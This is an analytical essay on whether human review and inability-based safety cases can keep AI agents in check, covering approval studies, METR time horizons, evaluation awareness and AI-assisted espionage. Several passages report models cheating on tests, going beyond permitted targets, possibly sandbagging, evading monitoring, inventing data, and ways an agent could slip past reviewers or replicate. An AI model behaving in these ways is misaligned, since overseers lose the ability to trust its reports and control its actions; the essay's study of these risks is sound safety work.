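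The most encouraging result comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial by the model's developers. Pathologists worked both with and without the model's help, and were more accurate with it. Adopting a wrong output caused harm, on the trial's strict definition, in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations. If all 12 harms came from those 120 errors, as the definition suggests, wrong outputs misled the pathologists about one time in ten. The low rate of harm was therefore due at least as much to the model's accuracy as to the pathologists' checking.

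People can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Automation bias occurred in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Excessive caution in a reviewer can end up weakening oversight of a dangerous AI. An employee who blocks many good payments will annoy her colleagues, and her company may respond by removing the check.

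People defer to AI more when disagreeing with it takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people also defer more when an output is harder to verify. The review reports that having the system explain its outputs does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

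### What people approve when an agent asks

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer, now provide some of the best evidence on human approval. Their users' task differs from the radiologists' because they may see hundreds of approval requests, nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely.

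Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the same commands.

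This result warrants caution. Anthropic published it while making the classifier the default in its own product, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People protecting their own files would probably do better, so the low starting point may be partly artificial. The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss because the environment was just as artificial early in a session as it was later.

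Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which proves little by itself because most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it begins, while a permission request may show one technical command in the middle of a task. People seem willing to refuse when they understand the proposal and their answer could change the result.

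Requests to run commands often don't give users enough information to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not give users the information they needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

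Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Participants who were asked to approve each action allowed 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals were reasonable. 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 35% let it read private messages.

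Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions that the assistant asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel safe, but the experiment was not designed to show why they were more permissive, and some of them joined after the initial random assignment had ended. "Never" would have protected them better because it does not depend on their paying attention later.

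Professional developers seem to behave similarly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% paid more attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, so people do try to focus on the requests where mistakes would do the most damage.

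Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Among developers who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at what the agents asked to do.

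### How small errors add up

A reviewer who is much better than the people in these studies will still miss things if there is enough to review. The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of harmful actions and her errors are independent of one another. The chance that she misses at least one of n harmful actions is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a reviewer has a 99% chance of catching each harmful action, independent of the others, she has a 9.6% chance of missing at least one out of 10 and a 63% chance of missing at least one out of 100. If she caught only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, she would have a 98% chance of missing at least one out of two.

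Human reviewers also need enough time to check what an agent proposes. Reviewing 1,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes 8.3 hours, and an agent may propose 1,000 more in much less time than that. Thirty seconds is not long enough to read an unfamiliar script.

The company could reserve her review for irreversible actions. Suppose there are 20 of these among the 1,000, and five of the 20 are harmful. She can spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour and 40 minutes. If she catches 99% of harmful actions, the chance that she misses at least one of the five is 4.9%. She probably couldn't review all 1,000 actions as carefully, and if reviewing them all reduced her catch rate to 90%, that chance would rise to 41%.

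This arrangement depends on somebody undoing the harmful actions that she no longer sees. It also depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the software wrongly labels 5% of irreversible actions as reversible, each harmful one gets past with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%

and the chance that at least one of the five does so rises to 26%. The sorting then matters more than the reviewer. It is not always easy, either. A company can delete a password that its agent has published, but it cannot make people forget it.

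The illustration so far assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent. Suppose instead that all 100 harmful actions look safe to anyone with a certain misunderstanding, and that the reviewer has a 1% chance of having it. Her chance of missing at least one harmful action falls from 63% to 1%, but if she misses one, she misses them all. In both cases she misses one action on average. Correlated errors are therefore less dangerous if a single miss would be disastrous, and far more dangerous if the harm requires many misses, as a gradual takeover of a company's accounts might.

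Correlated errors also make a second reviewer less useful. Two people who each catch 99% of harmful actions will both miss only one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they have the same blind spots. In Anthropic's results, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six of these, but would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Requiring human approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

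An agent trying to get past its reviewers could make errors even more correlated, by choosing actions that people tend to misjudge or by arguing for them persuasively. Nearly all the studies above concern errors that researchers planted or that systems made by accident, so they do not show how well people would do against such an agent.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens to review as AI produces more work. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer traditionally reviews before merging it into the main version. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests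 per engineer within a year.

When the company reached its target after ten months, it had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
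| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Given these percentages and the growth in the total, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while approving about twice as many without comment. Reviewers who approve code without comment may have read it and found nothing to fix, but their approval gives the company little evidence that anyone understood the code.

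Quality at the company did not suddenly fall. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and let developers choose when to adopt the tools. The company's human reviews may have been preventing fewer errors than people assumed, or automated reviews may have replaced them adequately. The results can't show how well the remaining human reviews would catch a rare but very harmful change, because such a change might never appear in the company's statistics on reversals.

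*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less uniform pattern in public software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Among people operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. The rate for the same category was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents cannot explain the whole difference.

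In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Hiring more reviewers would help for a while, but a company that uses agents to save labour is more likely to automate the review as well. People may then be in the loop for only a small and shrinking part of the work, so they would need to choose that part well.

### Can the law require effective oversight?

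The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its outputs, ignore or override them, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

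Article 26 adds duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Many of the coding agents described above would probably not count as high-risk.

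Article 14 deals well with overseers' understanding of the system and their power to refuse its output, but it is vaguer about time and incentives. It sets no minimum time for each decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may handle, and an employer could comply with its wording while rewarding staff for speed. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A general law could hardly set one figure for both credit scoring and surgery, but without any figure it is difficult to tell whether overseers are effective or merely present.

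*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a controversial algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, even if that human nearly always agrees with the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the decision instead of the people who built or bought the system.

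Poor oversight can still be better than none. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, whereas a hospital that automatically followed every suggestion would have rated none of them correctly. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, so it doesn't rely on oversight alone.

This reply works only if having a reviewer does not persuade people to use a system they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose an unsupervised system would cause 100 serious errors a year and a reviewer would catch 45 of them. The reviewer makes the system safer, but if an agency adopts it only because she is there, the system causes 55 errors a year that would not otherwise have happened. Whether adopting the system is worthwhile depends on how many errors the agency made before and what else the system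 achieves.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and, without abolishing human oversight, to provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as intended. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. An agency could collect some of that evidence through experiments like those above. It could insert known errors into ordinary work, without letting them take effect, and count how many its reviewers caught at the start and end of a shift. If they caught 14%, the agency would know it had to redesign the job, add a different kind of check or do without the system.

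## How can anyone show that an AI cannot act on its own?

Careless human review would matter less if the AI system could do little harm by itself. Developers often claim this, but "the AI can't do that" may mean three things. An agent that drafts payments may lack the ability to make a fraudulent transfer, because it gets lost halfway through the bank's website. It may lack access, because nobody has given it a password. Or it may have both the skill and the password, and hold back only because its developers told it to.

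| Limit | Evidence that it holds | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: the system fails even when it tries | Tests in which people help it to perform as well as it can | A better model, better controlling software, more computing time or new tools |
| Access: the system has no channel to act through | Inspection of its network, accounts and permissions, and attempts to get past them | A new connection, a mistake in the set-up, or a person who acts for the system |
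| Instruction: developers told or trained it not to | Its behaviour in many situations, including ones where breaking the rule would help it | An unusual request, a task it can't finish within the rules, or further training |

Evidence that an AI is limited in one way can easily be mistaken for evidence that it is limited in another. A chatbot that has never moved money may lack an account, so its record doesn't show what it would do with one. A model that refuses to write a harmful program may still be able to write it. A system's autonomy level doesn't show what keeps it from doing more, because it measures only how much the system does by itself.

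Instructions are the easiest limit to impose and probably the hardest to verify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But a result of 0% only puts an upper limit on the true rate, as with the 3,000 test tasks in the earlier example. With 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the same level of confidence.

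### Arguing from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For AI, the simplest kind is based on inability, meaning that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. Like the argument from limits, it doesn't require knowing the system's goals. It has four steps.

1. The developer describes the harmful outcome and lists the abilities it requires.
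2. Testers choose tasks that need those abilities but are easier than the real thing, so that a system that fails at the tasks would almost certainly fail at the real thing too.
3. They try hard to make the system succeed. They switch off its refusals, give it good tools and plenty of computing time, and let it try repeatedly. Evaluators call this elicitation. Without it, a failure may only show that the testers used the system badly.
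4. They set the highest acceptable result well below the level that would be dangerous. This margin has to cover abilities the tests missed and improvements that people find later.

The margin has to be wide because a system's chance of completing a long plan can rise very quickly as it gets better at each step. Suppose the harm takes five independent steps. A system that succeeds at each step half the time will complete all five about 3% of the time, but a new model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete all five about 59% of the time. Testers who tried only the whole plan would see the earlier system fail nearly every time, and might not notice that models were getting better at the individual steps.

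Listing the required abilities is also hard. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists high capability, consistent pursuit of goals over long periods, and situational awareness (a system's knowledge that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use). Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, but warn that not every route to catastrophe needs all five. An argument that an AI lacks a required ability therefore covers only the route it describes. It also fails if somebody supplies the missing ability, as when an agent that can't pass an identity check pays a person to pass it.

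METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, comes close to this pattern. METR considered two dangers: automated AI research and rogue replication, in which a system copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. It had already concluded small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create either danger, so it asked whether the new model was a small improvement. METR found no risky change in the model's architecture, its training incentives or the actions available to it. It also estimated that the model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This estimate fitted the earlier trend, and METR judged the model low-risk.

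The argument is persuasive mainly because the margin was so wide. A system that often fails at an afternoon's programming is unlikely to keep itself running in secret for months. But performance on software tasks is only indirect evidence about replication, and the conclusion depends on the earlier one about GPT-5. Many small improvements can also add up to a large one. In March 2026, about four months after publishing its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated at least 16 hours. This was roughly six times as long, although METR had enlarged its set of tasks between the two estimates.

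By late 2026, OpenAI had stopped claiming that its best model fell below every serious threshold for automating AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the level below "Critical". OpenAI now also relies on monitoring and stronger containment, so its case for safety depends more on access and instructions than it did a year earlier.

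### What a time horizon measures

The figures of 2 hours 42 minutes and 16 hours are time horizons. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

To compute a horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has only estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, using tools and controlling software that METR has adjusted on a separate set of tasks to get good results from the model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve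 to the agent's successes and failures. We can write it as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A horizon of 16 hours measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They can also succeed at tasks beyond their horizon, whereas an inability argument would need a limit beyond which they always fail. If h = 16 hours and, for illustration, β = 1, the agent completes 80% of 4-hour tasks and 9% of 160-hour tasks, which are about a month's work for a person. With ten independent attempts at one 160-hour task, it would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once.

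Real attempts are not independent, so repetition is less useful than it would be if they were. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also knows least about the far end of the curve. One of the main researchers behind the measure explains in a list of its limitations (METR, 2026) that the curve has too few parameters to fit the lowest and highest success rates separately.

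METR has also been running out of difficult tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the suite it uses for its current public measurements, only 31 take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, that 6.5-fold range equals about 11 months of progress. A developer who wanted a one-year margin would need nearly all of it to cover the measurement uncertainty.

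The results for GPT-5.6 Sol were even harder to interpret, because the model often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of controlling software. METR (2026) gave three values for the model's 50% time horizon in June 2026.

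| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR warned that none of these is a robust measurement. How to count cheating depends partly on what the number is for. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure, but someone who wants to know whether a system could get around an obstacle has a reason to count at least some of it as ability.

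METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of their review, but cautioned the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Horizon estimates also depend on statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems,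 while difficulty rises with length almost everywhere else. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who assumes that every doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of progress may misjudge how long a margin will last.

METR released new results in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The models did worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. A time horizon for programming would not reveal this weakness in present systems.

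Published results can also lag behind the models that companies use. The Indian Express reports that METR, in its November assessment of Anthropic, identified three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October 2026. Evidence that a public model lacks some ability does not show that a newer internal model lacks it.

### Nobody fights back in a test

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a clear criterion for success, and nobody works against the agent while it does them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the ability to solve technical problems from strategic competence, the ability to act effectively when others respond. A strategically competent system anticipates what its opponents will do, divides its resources sensibly, and changes its plan when they interfere.

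Opposition makes mistakes harder to recover from. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can notice a mistake and try again, it will almost certainly finish. If any mistake alerts somebody who shuts it down, its chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a plan of 500 steps, the chance is less than 1%. A programming test usually lets the agent try again, whereas an attempt to take power often would not.

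None of METR's time-horizon tasks involves extended interaction with a human. The researcher who listed the measure's limitations observes that most projects that take people months require collaboration, so it isn't clear what a horizon of several years would mean. A system with that horizon might be able to do the job alone, or it might need the same feedback an employee gets from a manager, and the difference would matter a great deal if the system were trying to take power.

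Tests of self-replication come closer to the ability that worries people. They measure whether a system can do the tasks needed to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. The UK's AISI reported that leading models' success rate on its tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but cautioned that this does not show the models could replicate under real conditions. A high average may also hide a task that the models usually fail. Even without such a task, if replication took four independent stages and a system succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Still, the success rate rose so fast that a developer could not rely for long on earlier failures as evidence that AI systems cannot replicate.

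Ordinary work also provides evidence. OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks models can complete in real research are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's results suggest, and that the gap is growing. Within OpenAI, the length of task that models could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

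This is good evidence that present agents cannot replace a research team. Real work is messy, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. But OpenAI's figure is weaker evidence that agents cannot act on their own. An agent may need help because it lacks information, such as what the team decided last week, rather than skill. People may also step in to change what they asked for. And if more than half of the successful tasks needed help, a substantial share may have needed none. Showing that agents cannot act on their own requires evidence that they almost never succeed alone, not just that they succeed less reliably than an employer would want.

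### Testing the environment as well as the model

In 2026, AI agents from several developers reached real outside systems from test environments, some of which people had believed were isolated. Better tests of the models' abilities would not have revealed that the environments were open. The environment limits what an agent can reach, so somebody has to check the environment itself.

Showing that an AI cannot act on its own means listing every connection, account and permission through which its outputs can have an effect, and then trying to get past the restrictions. The list has to include people and other software, because even the read-only system described earlier could affect a database through them. People who did not build the environment should also test the restrictions, since its builders are likely to overlook the same mistake twice.

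Access is easier to check than the other two limits because engineers can inspect it without knowing anything about the model's goals. They can confirm that a computer has no network connection, for example, whatever the model intends. But most useful agents need some access. The payment agent can't pay suppliers without its connection to the bank.

What an AI can access also depends partly on its ability. A more capable model may get past a restriction by finding a flaw that earlier models could not, even if nobody has changed the environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated by exploiting bugs in tests that METR had designed. Developers therefore need to check the environment again when they install a new model, as well as when they add a tool or change a setting.

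### When a model recognises a test

Testers usually assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. This assumption is less safe when a model can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Such a model might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also behave better than usual in a test of whether it obeys instructions.

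Both responses weaken negative results, in which testers look for something dangerous and don't find it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability. A test finds the ability 95% of the time in a capable model that tries its best, and never finds it where it is absent. A negative result then lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to about 5%. But if a capable model had a 50% chance of recognising the test and holding back, the same result would lower it only to about 34%. Repeating the test may not help much, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again. This problem affects positive results less, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks, although it may cheat.

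In 2023, Hadshar listed situational awareness as something a dangerous system would need. Recent models already have a good deal of it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. According to OpenAI statements quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring in some tests.

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, when its scores on some of OpenAI's biological tests fell slightly. One outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in the same field, while another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. His explanation is possible, but the tests may also have measured different skills, or the scores may have varied by chance. Testers can't tell which explanation is right from a low score alone, but they can try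 to find out by training a copy of the model to do its best on the test or by making the test more like ordinary work.

Evaluation awareness also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra's 0% rate of going outside its permitted target in OpenAI's test could therefore mean that training had worked, or that the model recognised the test. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without showing it.

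METR thinks that an ordinary test before release cannot settle whether an AI can act on its own, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. Records of real work are useful because nobody has staged them, and OpenAI found several incidents by monitoring its internal use of its models. But a developer can collect these records only after it has started using the model.

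## Can people use a limited AI to disempower others?

Requiring a person to approve an AI's actions can protect others only from actions that person would reject. Suppose an employee who must approve an AI agent's payments is committing fraud. She understands a fraudulent payment, has plenty of time to consider it and is free to refuse it, but she approves it because the money is going to her own account.

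### When the human supplies the goal

Carlsmith's three properties (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness) describe a dangerous AI system, but people could supply some of them. The argument is simple:

1. People and an AI can seize power together if, between them, they have advanced capability, can plan, and understand what power would bring.
2. People can already plan and understand power, and some of them want a great deal of it.
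3. So an AI that supplies only the capability could be enough.

If an intelligence agency had an AI that was extraordinarily good at cyber operations and at influencing people but never set its own goals, the agency's officers would choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and work out what to do if another country noticed. The AI would do everything else. People outside the agency could lose power to it even though the AI did only what its users asked.

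People might be able to use AI to disempower others before AI could take over by itself, because this demands less of the AI. How much earlier depends on whether AI systems become very capable long before they can plan. That seemed more likely when models could answer difficult questions but couldn't carry out long tasks. Agents now plan and complete some tasks that take skilled people many hours, so capability and planning seem to be developing together. The danger doesn't require such a gap, though, because an obedient AI that can plan is even more useful to a would-be ruler than one that can't.

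The people and the AI together can fairly be described as an agent with all three properties, so one could object that Carlsmith's argument already covers them. But misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Making an AI pursue what its user intends would fix the misalignment between them, but it would also give a malicious user a better tool. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. However, societies have long experience of dealing with human conspirators, who have to communicate, obtain resources and agree on what to do. Investigators can look for signs of this without understanding how the AI works.

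Another objection is that every powerful technology is dangerous in the wrong hands. Stuxnet, the program the United States developed to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also had no goals of its own. Defenders of the argument reply that advanced AI would be useful for far more purposes than any weapon, that people could copy it almost for free, and that it could keep improving. This reply is only partly convincing, because people can also use a general-purpose technology to protect themselves, and copying a model does not supply the computers to run it.

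A better reply is that AI could replace the people whose help an attacker would otherwise need. For Stuxnet, people had to spend years planning, gather detailed intelligence and coordinate carefully. Any of them could have refused to take part or warned somebody. An AI that did most of their work would remove many of those opportunities.

### What operators delegate to an AI

The best-known evidence on this division of work comes from espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

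Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets, approved each major escalation and made the final decision about which data to take. According to Anthropic, this required perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

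The AI in GTG-1002's attack seems to have worked at level A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, where people give input only on critical decisions. A company could use much the same arrangement to make its accounting safer, but GTG-1002's operators reviewed the AI's work to make sure that the attack succeeded.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers' review therefore made the operation more harmful, because it caught mistakes that would have wasted their time.

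TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that outside experts thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the AI's autonomy and played down the human role, and that some researchers suspected the claims were marketing. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accuses the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments will regulate open-source models out of existence.

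Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its models, and outsiders cannot easily check an estimate based on its own records. It is also unclear what "80% to 90%" measures. Counting individual actions would favour the AI, which made thousands of requests, often several per second, but a single human decision about whom to attack may matter more than a thousand requests. If people did more of the work than Anthropic reported, the case is weaker evidence that AI can replace skilled helpers. Human involvement would still not have been a safeguard, because the people involved wanted the attack to succeed.

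Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken. In one case, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

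Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse suggests that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate the work, rather than in technical skill. This supports the idea that people can supply the strategy and rely on the AI for much of the skill. However, the analysis excludes attackers Anthropic didn't catch, and the company chose the cases in its September report because they were unusual.

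The September report also says little about what the same people could do with the most capable models. None of the misuse it describes involved Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another model. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The absence of attacks using Mythos may therefore reflect those safeguards or attackers' lack of access, and doesn't show that the model would be of little use to attackers without the safeguards.

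These break-ins caused serious harm, but they are far from permanent disempowerment. The victims could still change their passwords, call the police and rebuild their systems. The AI's provider could also cut off the attackers, and Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them over about ten days. No provider can cut off an attacker who runs a model on his own computers.

Some users in the September report built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents, a kind of misuse more closely connected to disempowerment than the others. A government that can do this with few staff may find it easier to stop its opponents from organising, and so to keep power.

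### Can an AI make up for missing expertise?

People with harmful aims may also lack skills that they cannot leave to software. Laboratory work is a good test because somebody still has to do it by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

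The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of those without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that, even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The language-model group also got further through the procedures, with a higher proportion completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

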